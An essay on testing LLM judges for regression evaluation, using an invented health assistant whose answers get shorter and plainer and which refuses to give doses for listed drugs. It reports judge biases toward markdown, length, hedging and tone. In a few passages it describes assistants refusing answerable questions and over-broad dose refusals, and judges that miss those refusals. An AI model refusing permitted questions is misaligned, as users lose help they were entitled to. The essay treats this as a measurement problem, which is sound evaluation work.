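|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pairwise | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Pointwise | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Pointwise | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o judged answers to questions it had itself got wrong, its pointwise verdicts were barely better than chance without a human reference. Having it write a reference first didn't help, because it then graded against its own mistake. Giving it a human reference fixed most of the problem.

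This could hide a factual loss. Suppose the old health assistant correctly warned that two medicines interact, and the new one says they are safe together. A judge that lacks this information has nothing to check the new answer against. If it treats the medicines as safe together, it will mark the old answer down for the warning and report the update as an improvement.

A stronger judge helps only to the extent that it knows more. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges 1,100 claims to check, with and without the source document. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. All three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and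 0.795 with it. The claims depend on particular documents that no judge could be expected to know. Medical facts are more widely published, so paying for a better judge should improve accuracy more on health questions than it did here.

One of Kumar and colleagues' examples closely resembles the health assistant's case. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that it couldn't answer from its passages. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in any of three runs. When it also saw the passages, it noted that one gave a price range per square foot. A judge that can't see what information the assistant had can mistake an unnecessary refusal for prudence.

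The judge's own idea of the answer can also cause false alarms. On short factual questions, Kumar and colleagues' judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. They attribute this to the judge forming its own answer to the question and using it as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause remains uncertain.

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found the opposite tendency across three languages, with judges giving too much credit to wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the reversals generally agreed with a sample of human annotations. The two results aren't necessarily in conflict, because a judge that has to search for defects, as in much of Kumar and colleagues'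 work, will probably flag more than one that only has to mark an answer correct or incorrect. The same model may therefore be too harsh in one set-up and too generous in another, and a team can't look up which error to expect in its own.

### Whose answer should be the reference?

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested giving judges reference answers on open-ended tasks such as chat and summarisation. Eleven open-weight judges chose between pairs of answers from five datasets with human labels. They matched the human choice 72.3% of the time with a basic prompt and no reference, and 79.1% of the time with GPT-4o's answers as references and instructions for using them.

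Most of that gain depended on the instructions, since a prompt with the same references but little guidance reached only 74.0%. The gain was also mainly in weaker judges. Llama-3-8B improved from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B only went from 85.2% to 85.9%, so a team that already uses a strong judge shouldn't expect a seven-point gain.

The instructions need care in a regression test because they tell the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. In a variant that scored almost as well (77.7%), the judge picks the answer closer to the reference in meaning and style. If the reference is the old model's answer, the judge will then count the intended change as a loss. The old version will match its own earlier answers almost perfectly, and the new one will lose points for the missing bullet points and background.

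Old answers are convenient references because the team already has them and a reviewer may have approved them, but other answers can be acceptable too. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge that checked sentences in news summaries. Given the article, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When they added a human-written summary of the same article, it flagged 70%, close to the 80% it flagged with neither text. They think the judge was treating facts missing from the human summary as unsupported, even though the article supported them.

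When a question has a single right answer, a reference answer helps the judge more than the source does. On short factual questions, balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. Some health questions also have one right answer, such as whether two medicines interact. Others, such as what causes headaches, can be explained well in many ways, and a reference for these could do more harm than good.

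Even a reference with the right content may be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that reference-based judging wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references had gaps. Human annotators had found 26 answers factually correct that were wrong according to the dataset's references. Judges with only the references gave these answers mean scores of about 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. So a match with the reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it's wrong.

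References also lower scores for tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to other software, even though these leave less room for style. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), judges scored the same calls with and without seeing the correct one, and they consistently gave higher scores without it. This may be because judges penalise small deviations from the correct call. A team that adds references halfway through a series of tests could mistake the lower scores for a regression.

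### Listing the facts an answer must contain

For the health assistant, a list of required facts avoids much of the trouble with model answers. The list for a headache question might include three warning signs: a sudden severe headache, a headache with fever and a stiff neck, and a headache with confusion or weakness on one side. An answer passes if it mentions them, whether in bullet points or in two plain sentences. The background on causes, which the company agreed to give up, isn't on the list, so leaving it out doesn't count against the answer.

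The judge then answers a narrow question about each fact, and the prompt can require it to quote the words that state the fact. Kumar and colleagues tried a similar method with source documents, numbering the sentences and making the judge cite one for every complaint. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of real errors found dropped by only half a percentage point.

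Writing the lists takes expert time. The financial professionals needed about an hour for each question and reference answer, and at that rate 220 health prompts would take about 220 hours. A fact list should take less time because it is shorter than a full answer, and having a model draft it for an expert to check would also save time. Krumdick and colleagues compared references on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Averaged over five judges, kappa was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.46 with no reference. Kappa fell to 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain mistakes. Checking the list therefore matters more than who drafts it, and an unchecked list could be worse than none.

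As with a rubric, the judge can overlook whatever the list leaves out. An answer could include all three warning signs and also claim that aspirin is safe for small children. To catch that, the judge can be given a trusted source in a separate call, such as a medicine's official leaflet, and asked whether the answer contradicts it. The judge may need only part of the source. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, showing it only the sentences nearest each claim, 11% of the text, preserved 98% of its ability to find errors, though false complaints rose slightly.

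A list also doesn't completely replace the judge's opinion. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the judge to rely only on the information given, but judges don't always follow such instructions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped reference answers for ones that conflicted with the judges' stored knowledge, and the judges often failed to grade by the reference. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges sometimes identified a reference as wrong and overruled it. This gives some protection against mistakes in the list, but the judge can also overrule a correct fact that it assesses as false.

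### Scoring one answer or comparing two

In pairwise judging, the judge doesn't have to decide what a 5 out of 7 means, which helps because absolute scores are unreliable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* finds that pointwise scores without references change when the same judge runs again, cluster near the top of the scale and often tie. If most answers from both versions get a 6, a small quality loss may not show up in the scores.

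The evidence that pairwise comparisons are more repeatable than pointwise judgements is mostly indirect. Krumdick and colleagues found that pairwise verdicts agreed with people more than pointwise ones did. However, each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer, which is usually an easier choice than one between answers from neighbouring versions of a product, and they warn against treating the gap as a general comparison of the two methods. Pointwise judging can also be very stable, as it was for single yes-or-no criteria in the rubric interference study. Narrowing the question may improve repeatability as much as switching to pairs.

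Pairs also introduce order effects, as in the trade-off tests, and the size of these effects depends on the language as well as the judge. In *BabelJudge* (2026), a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, had an order consistency of only 0.480 in Swahili, so swapping the two answers changed its verdict about half the time. Its accuracy in Swahili was still 66%, so accuracy alone would not reveal the inconsistency. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI dental hygiene coach, avoids order effects by scoring each response in a separate prompt.

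The usual way to balance out a judge's preference for the first answer is to run every pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This does nothing about a preference for bullet points, since the bulleted answer has them in either position.

Adding more judges doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. *MILE-RefHumEval* (Srun, Rastin and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models which of two answers was better and took the majority vote. On 80 open-ended questions, the vote matched the human label 63.75% of the time, the same accuracy as a rival method that used GPT-4.1-mini alone in several roles. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* points out that consistency doesn't prove quality either, citing two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with a human panel's ratings.

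Showing the judge both versions side by side has mixed effects when an update changes the register. The old answer serves as an informal reference, so the judge can see, for example, that the new answer leaves out a warning sign. But the judge can also see that the old answer is longer and gives more background, and may reward it for that.

A pairwise result also hides the size of a loss. Suppose the judge perceives an average difference of $\Delta$ between the new answer and the old one, and individual comparisons vary around it with a normal distribution and standard deviation $s$. Without ties, the new version's win rate is

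$$\Pr(\text{new wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new answers are worse by 0.1 points with a spread of 0.05, they win only 2% of comparisons. If they are worse by a full point with a spread of 2, they win 31%. The loss is ten times as large, but the win rate looks much better. A win rate reflects how consistent a difference is at least as much as how big it is.

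Averages of pointwise scores can also hide a few serious losses, but a win rate counts every defeat equally, however serious. If the new health assistant won 120 of the 220 comparisons, its win rate would be 55%, which the team might see as an improvement. But all 120 wins could be for slightly plainer sentences, while ten of the 100 defeats were for leaving out warning signs. The team needs the fact list to find those ten, whichever format it uses for the overall score.

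### Telling the judge what was meant to change

A judge prompt usually favours longer or shorter answers, even when it doesn't mention the update. The pairwise prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) includes an instruction not to let length influence the evaluation, but its criteria include depth and level of detail, some of which the health team has agreed to give up. Shi and colleagues' prompt instead calls for brief answers without verbose explanation. A false alarm under one prompt might disappear under the other, although neither mentions the intended change.

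The obvious solution is to tell the judge the company's standard. The most relevant evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues, who used 166 answers to questions about retrieved passages and varied whether the judge saw the question, the source and a statement of what counted as a defect. The statement removed 3.59 false complaints per error-free answer, more than anything else they varied, but it didn't help the judge find more errors, whereas the source did. They had predicted a somewhat different pattern and did this breakdown after seeing the results, so it is better treated as a tentative guide than as an established rule. It does suggest that stating the intention can reduce false alarms but can't be expected to reveal missed losses.

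Judges don't take everything in a prompt into account. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, stating what would count as acceptable lowered the share of satisfied requirements that the judge reported as broken from 55% to 41%, still a high false-alarm rate. More detail can even increase false alarms. A list of 25 kinds of error raised the share of errors found by 7.7 percentage points, but it raised the false-alarm rate by 19 points.

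ContextualJudgeBench tests whether judges can assess answers against supplied context, which the benchmark treats as the reference, as *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) explains. Kumar and colleagues observe that the benchmark can't measure what the context adds, because the context is always supplied. Measuring how much a note about the update helps the judge would require the same judge to assess the same answers with and without the note.

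The prompt can describe how the assistant should answer without telling the judge which answer is the revised version. Only the standard is relevant to the score. A judge that knows which answer is new might assume that revision improved it, or might look harder for damage, and either would bias the comparison. Irrelevant material can change verdicts. When Kumar and colleagues gave their judge the source for a different question, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A wrong document differs from a "revised" label, so this result is only a reason for caution.

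### Two wordings for the health assistant

In the invented example, the team's original judge prompt was blind to the intended change:

> Below are a health question and an assistant's answer. Rate the answer from 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent) for how correct, complete and useful it is to the person asking. Name any error or omission that lowers your rating, then give the rating.

The informed wording is identical, with one paragraph added at the end:

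> The assistant should answer in at most 120 words of plain prose. It may leave out background on causes, extra examples and rare explanations for a symptom. It should decline to name doses of certain prescription drugs. Do not lower the rating for any of these, or because an answer is longer or uses lists. Answers must still be factually correct, respond directly to the question and include every warning sign that calls for urgent care. The assistant should still answer questions about side effects, interactions and what a drug is for.

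The sentence about longer answers is there because the judge also scores the old version with this prompt. Without it, the judge might mark the old answers down for breaking a rule that didn't apply to them. The last sentence makes the judge less likely to excuse a refusal that goes beyond the dose rule, though how well judges follow a stated safety policy is a separate problem.

Suppose the team runs both prompts on both sets of answers and gets these invented means:

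| Prompt | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 5.6 | 5.2 | −0.4 |
| Informed | 5.5 | 5.4 | −0.1 |

The effect of the disclosure on the comparison is the difference between the two differences:

$$(5.4 - 5.5) - (5.2 - 5.6) = 0.3$$

The team needs all four mean scores for this. The new version's score rose by only 0.2, and the old version's fell by 0.1 despite the instruction about longer answers.

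So 0.3 of the original 0.4-point drop depends on whether the judge is given the company's standard. The scores don't establish that this 0.3 is a false alarm and the remaining 0.1 a real loss. The blind judge may have been penalising brevity, in which case the informed score is closer to the truth. Or telling the informed judge that some omissions are fine may have made it lenient about all of them, including a missing warning sign.

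To tell these apart, someone has to read the answers whose ratings changed most between the two prompts, along with the judge's reasons. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* scores judges by their stated reasons because a judge can easily flag the right answer for the wrong reason. If the blind judge's reasons cite missing background and the informed judge's don't, the disclosure worked as intended. But if the criticism missing from the informed judge's reasons is that the answer no longer mentions a stiff neck, the disclosure hid a real loss of quality.

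A result near zero would also be ambiguous, because the judge may have had no bias against the new register or may have ignored the added paragraph. And if the judge can't recognise that two medicines interact, it will give the dangerous answer the same high score under both prompts.

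## Judging answers whose style has changed: format, length and hedging

In the invented example, the update removes the bullet points, shortens the text and makes the language plainer. A judge can mark down one change and reward another, so its biases may add up or partly cancel in the overall score. Researchers measure each bias separately by changing one feature of an answer, keeping the content fixed and checking whether the verdict changes.

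### Bullet points and headings

The most direct test of format is in *Judging the Judges*. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, ten in each of five areas, and wrote every answer in two versions with the same content. One version used markdown, the markup that chat windows display as headings, bullet points and bold type, and the other was plain prose. Five judges compared the versions in both orders, with ties allowed. The bias score is

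$$b = \Pr(\text{markdown wins}) - \Pr(\text{prose wins})$$

so a judge that ignores format scores 0 and one that always picks markdown scores 1. Without ties, a score of 0.76 means that markdown won 88% of the comparisons.

| Judge | Bias, all questions | Bias, factual questions | Bias, creative writing | Picked markdown on the 30 pairs people also saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 97% |
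| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.45 | 53% |

All five judges preferred markdown overall, though GPT-4o only slightly. The preference was stronger on factual questions, the closest of the five areas to health information, where Claude Sonnet 4 picked markdown every time. It was weaker in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose. With ten questions per area the individual figures are rough, but they vary too much for a team to apply a judge's average to its own prompts.

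*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measures format preference by putting a single bullet in front of a factual answer, and notes that the result depends on the answer's length. A figure measured on one-line answers may therefore not hold for 120-word answers.

The last column of the table comes from a check on whether readers share the preference. Two people, a volunteer and the researcher who wrote *Judging the Judges*, looked at 30 of the pairs with the formatting displayed and chose the version they would rather read and use. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance, so which version reads better seems to be largely a matter of taste.

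With so few pairs and people, the human figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The top of that range, 70%, is far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% but close to Llama's 73%. Llama's figure understates its preference for markdown because it often picked neither version. When it did pick a winner, it chose markdown 96% of the time. Counted the same way, GPT-4o chose markdown 57% of the time, the same as the people did.

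### Length: from rewarding long answers to punishing padding

Early LLM judges favoured long answers. In studies from 2023 and 2024 described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), GPT-4 tended to pick the longer of two answers of similar quality. Other work found this preference even when the long answer was wrong. One explanation, from a further study, is that longer answers won mainly because they contained more information. If so, a judge assessing the health assistant may react more to the missing background on causes, which the company has agreed to give up, than to the word count.

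To separate length from information, *Judging the Judges* uses 50 pairs of answers in which one averages 64 words and the other pads it to an average of 178 without adding facts. The scale is the same as before, but a positive score now means a preference for the longer answer. Llama scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12.

The same judges also compared 25 full answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length, and picked the full answer 88% to 100% of the time. This is limited evidence that they detect missing content, because a judge that always picked the longer text would score 100%. The evidence is stronger for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter text when the extra words were filler. Cutting more than half of an answer is also a much less subtle loss than dropping one warning sign.

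Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested smaller omissions. They paired correct answers with flawed ones, and in a quarter of the pairs the flawed answer left out one essential condition, such as a contraindication (a reason not to take a medicine). Seven judges picked the complete answer in 86% to 95% of these pairs. The researchers also made 30 harder pairs by adding a small flaw to the complete answer and some true statements to the incomplete one. The judges then picked the complete answer only 33% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate judge overall on both sets, scored 86% on the original omissions and 37% on the harder ones. An evaluator who chooses a judge for its overall accuracy could therefore get one that is poor at noticing what a shorter answer has lost.

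Newer judges have reversed the old preference for padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested two older judges and five from 2026. For 500 maths and science questions they had two answers that reached the same correct result, one of them written more clearly. GPT-4-Turbo then padded one of the two with redundant sentences. Because judges also change some verdicts by chance, the researchers sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that occurred anyway:

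$$\text{excess} = \text{changes after the edit} - \text{changes on resending}$$

Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, changed 18% of its verdicts when the better answer was padded and 1% when it got the same prompt again, an excess of 17 percentage points. The table also includes a test in which GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one answer in an emotional tone.

| Judge | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer | Emotional tone on either answer |
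|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3 | 19 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 | 35 |

Padding the worse answer hardly affects the 2026 judges, since they mostly reject that answer already. The original benchmark included only this test, which on its own would suggest that length bias had disappeared. But these judges now mark down the better answer when it is padded, although the prompt told them not to let length influence the evaluation.

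Some of the changed verdicts are probably sound. The padded answers repeat themselves and add phrases like "interestingly enough", which many readers would dislike too. The two answers to each question also differ mainly in clarity, and padding makes the clearer one less clear. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people check the rewritten answers, so nobody knows how many of the changed verdicts people would agree with.

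Reward models, which give each answer a single score for use in training, show a similar split. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred a correct maths solution to an incorrect one 85% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 71% when it was verbose. For a model built on the older DeBERTa architecture, the figures were 50% and 84% respectively.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on the MT-Bench questions, and concludes that the bias is now a much smaller practical concern. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) are more cautious in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, which found that stronger judges had less verbosity bias across four datasets but still had some. A judge that shows little bias on ordinary answers could still react strongly to deliberate padding, and an update that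 deliberately shortens every answer is closer to that case.

GPT-4o's results depended heavily on the test. It was neutral in *Judging the Judges* and barely changed its judgments in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. But when Li and colleagues doubled the length of the wrong answer in each pair, GPT-4o changed about a third of its verdicts, compared with 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three tests may have used different versions of GPT-4o. The tasks also differed. Li and colleagues' test required the judge to find a subtle error, which the extra text may have made harder to find.

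For the health assistant, then, word count alone doesn't predict which answers the judge will prefer. If the old answers were repetitive, a recent judge may score the new ones higher, possibly by enough to offset a missing warning sign. The same judge may prefer the old answers if they contained useful background.

### Hedging

The best-known test of hedging is EMBER, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). It adds phrases that strengthen a claim ("very confidently") or weaken it ("I'm not sure") without changing the claim, using the phrases that language models produce most often. One dataset has 2,000 answers to factual questions, and the judge is given a reference answer and marks each one correct or incorrect. The other has 823 instructions, each with a correct and an incorrect response, and covers all nine combinations of strengthened, weakened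 and unmarked wording across the two responses.

The small judge Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of 844 correct GPT-4 answers with no added phrase, 90.1% with a strengthening phrase and only 47.8% with a weakening one. The larger Llama-3-70B accepted 94.8%, 94.4% and 91.8%. Weakening phrases changed 47.4% of the small model's verdicts on these answers and 4.2% of the large model's, counting changes in either direction (the benchmark's "verdict switch rate").

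The small judge rejected more than half of the correct answers that sounded unsure, even though its prompt included the right answer. It rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they had no phrase expressing certainty or doubt, and 87.2% when they had one expressing doubt. The rate rose because the judge rejected more hedged answers, whether they were right or wrong. A team that tested it only on wrong answers would have concluded that hedging made it better at catching errors.

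All five judges in the study, including GPT-4o, were sensitive to the phrases, though larger models were less so. In a further test with answers from a stronger and a weaker model, adding weakening phrases to the stronger model's answers made the judges switch over 30% of their preferences to the weaker model. Human judges went by correctness and ignored the phrases.

These judges date from 2024, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. The closest later evidence comes from Li and colleagues. In a quarter of their pairs, the flawed answer removes a hedge, turning a qualified statement into an absolute one. The seven judges picked the qualified statement 94% to 99% of the time, so they don't simply reward confidence. But those hedges change what the answer claims, whereas "I'm not sure, but" only expresses doubt about the claim. A judge that handles the first kind of hedge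 well may still be swayed by the second. *Inside the Unfair Judge*, from July 2026, still includes changes of confidence among the surface edits it uses to produce biased scores.

The health team has to treat the two kinds of hedge differently. "This kind of headache is usually harmless" becomes false for some readers if a shorter answer drops "usually", so that word belongs with the facts the answer must contain. An opening such as "I can't be certain, but" is a matter of style, and the team can remove it without losing any medical content. A judge with the bias reported in EMBER would raise the score when either hedge is removed.

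### Formality and tone

Language models are good at identifying register. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini pairs of texts about the same event, such as a formal and a casual account of a changed restaurant booking. The model matched the texts to the right tone in 95% of 40 pairs and to the right audience in 92.5% of another 40. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) used the same model to label words such as "fire" as slang or literal in single sentences, with a precision of at least 0.92 in English, Hebrew and Russian.

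An LLM judge is useful for checking whether an update changed the style of answers as intended. A program can count words, but it can't easily tell whether an answer uses everyday language. Recognising register is a different task from ignoring it when scoring quality, so a judge that recognises a formal tone may still give it extra points.

In Li and colleagues' style test, GPT-4o rewrote both answers in each pair to sound more formal and authoritative, keeping the facts unchanged and the length within 20% of the original. The seven judges kept the same verdict on 91% to 98% of the pairs. GPT-4o mini, which was so good at recognising tone, had the lowest figure.

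However, this test is easier than the developer's problem, because both answers become formal and most of the judge's bias towards formality cancels out. When an update moves a model from a formal register to a plain one, only one of the two answers being compared changes style.

Lukassen and colleagues' tone test changes only one answer in each comparison. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to 150 questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and the 2026 judges changed 29 to 38 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. This effect was far larger than that of padding and no smaller than it was for GPT-4o. But the rewrites are extreme. In one, the assistant is angry about having to add up the prices of two cars and exclaims "for crying out loud". Some rewrites flipped almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, which suggests that a number of them damaged the answer in ways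 other than tone. The results are therefore weak evidence of how judges would treat a calm change from technical to everyday language.

The unedited pairs in that study may be closer to an ordinary change of register. The instructions for writing them asked for a worse answer that was as correct and complete as the better one, but less clear and coherent. Some of the worse answers used slang, such as one that works out the price of a pen correctly and concludes that "the pen's a dollar, dude". Another is pompous, and describes a longer walk at the zoo as "an elongated duration of ambulation". The 2026 judges picked the better answer 94% to 98% of the time. They were probably right, given how the pairs were designed, but the result also means that an answer with nothing wrong in its content can lose nearly every comparison because of how it's written.

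Style affects verdicts most when the answers are otherwise close. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text, so their confidence is visible. For most edits, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone was an exception and flipped confident verdicts too. Regression tests contain many close calls because two versions of the same assistant often give answers of similar quality.

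A model's probability can also shift without changing its verdict. Under four edits, including emotional tone, the typical decision model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts. If pointwise scores behave the same way, an average score can fall even though few pairwise verdicts would change.

### When style outweighs the facts

The studies above vary one feature at a time. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked how much style counts in the overall verdict. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and had the judge rate five criteria as well as the overall result. Averaged over four judges, the correlations with the overall score were as follows:

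| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The correlation for style is strong, but it doesn't show that style determined the verdict. The judge rated everything together, so a halo effect could have raised the style scores of answers it preferred for other reasons.

A second experiment gives better evidence because it changes the answers. Feuer and colleagues altered all of their top-scoring model's answers in one respect at a time. Making the answers bland and repetitive lowered the model's score by 8%. Changing one important fact in each answer, for example from "always" to "never", lowered it by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. GPT-4o mini did the compressing and was told not to remove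 or change any factual claim.

If the health team had used this judge in 2024, it could have seen a very large false drop in scores when answers got shorter, but only a small drop when an answer got a key fact wrong. However, the judge was GPT-4o mini, which is weak by today's standards, and text that a model has compressed as far as it can may be unpleasant to read. A judge may mark down both padding and extreme compression, so the fact that newer judges mark down padding doesn't show that the problem has gone away.

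There is a serious objection to calling any of this bias. Clear formatting helps people find what they need, a sarcastic health assistant is a bad one, and a judge that ignored style completely would miss part of what makes an answer useful. What the judge should not do is care about style much more than readers do, and matched pairs make it possible to measure that. Let $J$ be the judge's rate of choosing markdown and $H$ the human rate. The judge's lean away from an even split then has two parts:

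$$J - 0.5 = (H - 0.5) + (J - H)$$

For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 30 pairs in *Judging the Judges*, this gives $0.47 = 0.07 + 0.40$. People share 7 points of its 47-point lean, and the other 40 are bias. Even if the true human rate were 70%, the top of the margin of error, people would share only 20 of the 47 points. GPT-4o showed no bias in favour of markdown in the check.

The part that people share can be a real loss. The health company's statement allows the new version to drop background and extra examples, but not to give answers that are harder to use. If patients find warning signs faster in a list, plain prose has made the answers less useful, and the team should not dismiss the lower score as a false alarm.

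Human preference is an imperfect standard too. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which rich formatting and fake references swayed people as well as LLM judges. Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading models and found that human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated at 0.68 with HELM, a benchmark with known correct answers. The correlation for Arena-Hard-Auto's LLM judge was 0.40. These figures are imprecise because they cover only eight models, but they suggest that people's votes also reflect things other than correctness, though less than the judge's verdicts do. For health answers, asking people which warning signs they remember would be more informative than asking which version they like.

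### What the remedies leave behind

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore style. *Judging the Judges* recommends this as one option for formatting, but it may not be enough. Lukassen and colleagues' prompt told the judge not to consider length, yet padding still changed 10 to 19 verdicts per 100. The instruction may have helped somewhat, but they didn't run the tests without it, so the size of its effect is unknown.

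Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict measurably changes its format bias. *Judging the Judges* compares this approach with a basic prompt and with a combined method, which adds a rubric to the reasoning and runs each pair in both orders. The agreement figures in the table are for 400 human-labelled MT-Bench pairs.

| | Basic prompt | Step by step | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
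| Claude Sonnet 4: format bias | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: length bias | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: agreement with people | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: format bias | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: length bias | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: agreement with people | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Step-by-step reasoning reduces both judges' format bias on bullet points, but most of the bias remains. It can also make a judge favour long answers. GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 with the basic prompt, which is close to neutral, to 0.26 with step-by-step reasoning.

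With the combined method, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points, the largest gain in the study, but its format bias got slightly worse. Answers in ordinary pairs differ in many ways besides format, so a prompt can improve agreement without reducing format bias. In a comparison where every new answer has lost its bullet points, that bias would affect every pair. Choosing the prompt with the best agreement would therefore have made this judge worse for the health team's purpose.

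Using a more expensive judge does not solve format bias either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly stronger format bias than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a much stronger one than the open-weight Llama.

Removing the formatting from both versions before judging goes further, because the judge then can't reward bullet points. *Judging the Judges* also recommends this. It works best when the formatting is only decorative. If a program strips the bullets from an old health answer, it may leave a string of fragments that reads worse than the original. The judge might then mark the old answer down, making the new version look better than it is. Stripping also hides any real benefit the list had for readers, so the team needs to test that separately.

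Correcting bias inside the model has had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* adjusted reward models to remove the influence of length. Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy on correct verbose solutions rose from 71% to 81%, with almost no change on concise ones. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 84% to 47%, with no improvement on concise ones. It had scored well mostly because it preferred long answers, and without that preference it did no better than guessing. A team that uses a commercial judge through an online service usually can't edit the model.

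Length is the hardest feature to correct for when shorter answers are the goal. Some benchmarks adjust win rates for length after judging, and AdapAlpaca, a variant of the AlpacaEval benchmark, compares answers of similar length. Both approaches make sense for ranking chatbots whose answers happen to differ in length. But nearly every new answer from the health assistant is shorter than the old one, and any omission also makes an answer shorter. A correction that adds points for each word cut would therefore also add points when the new version leaves out a warning sign. To separate the effect of length from the effect of omissions, someone has to shorten the old answers while keeping every required fact.

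## Judging answers whose safety behaviour has changed: refusals and policies

The health assistant's other intended change is to decline to name the dose of any prescription drug on the company's list. If a user asks how much of a listed drug to take and the assistant refers them to a pharmacist, it has done what the company wants, though the user still doesn't know the dose. If it gives the same reply, word for word, to a user who asks about an ordinary painkiller that isn't on the list, it has broken the policy and failed the user.

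That makes "which answer is better?" an ambiguous question. For both drugs, an old answer that names the right dose is more useful to the person asking than the refusal. Under the company's policy, the refusal is better for the listed drug and worse for the painkiller. A change of style can leave the content intact, so a judge that ignored style would still judge the content correctly. But a refusal removes the content, and whether that counts as a loss depends on a policy that appears in neither answer.

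### How users and judges rate refusals

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) measured how much LLM judges and users disagree about refusals. The data came from Chatbot Arena, where people put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. Pasch kept the 49,938 comparisons with one prompt and one reply from each model, and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs, with ties allowed.

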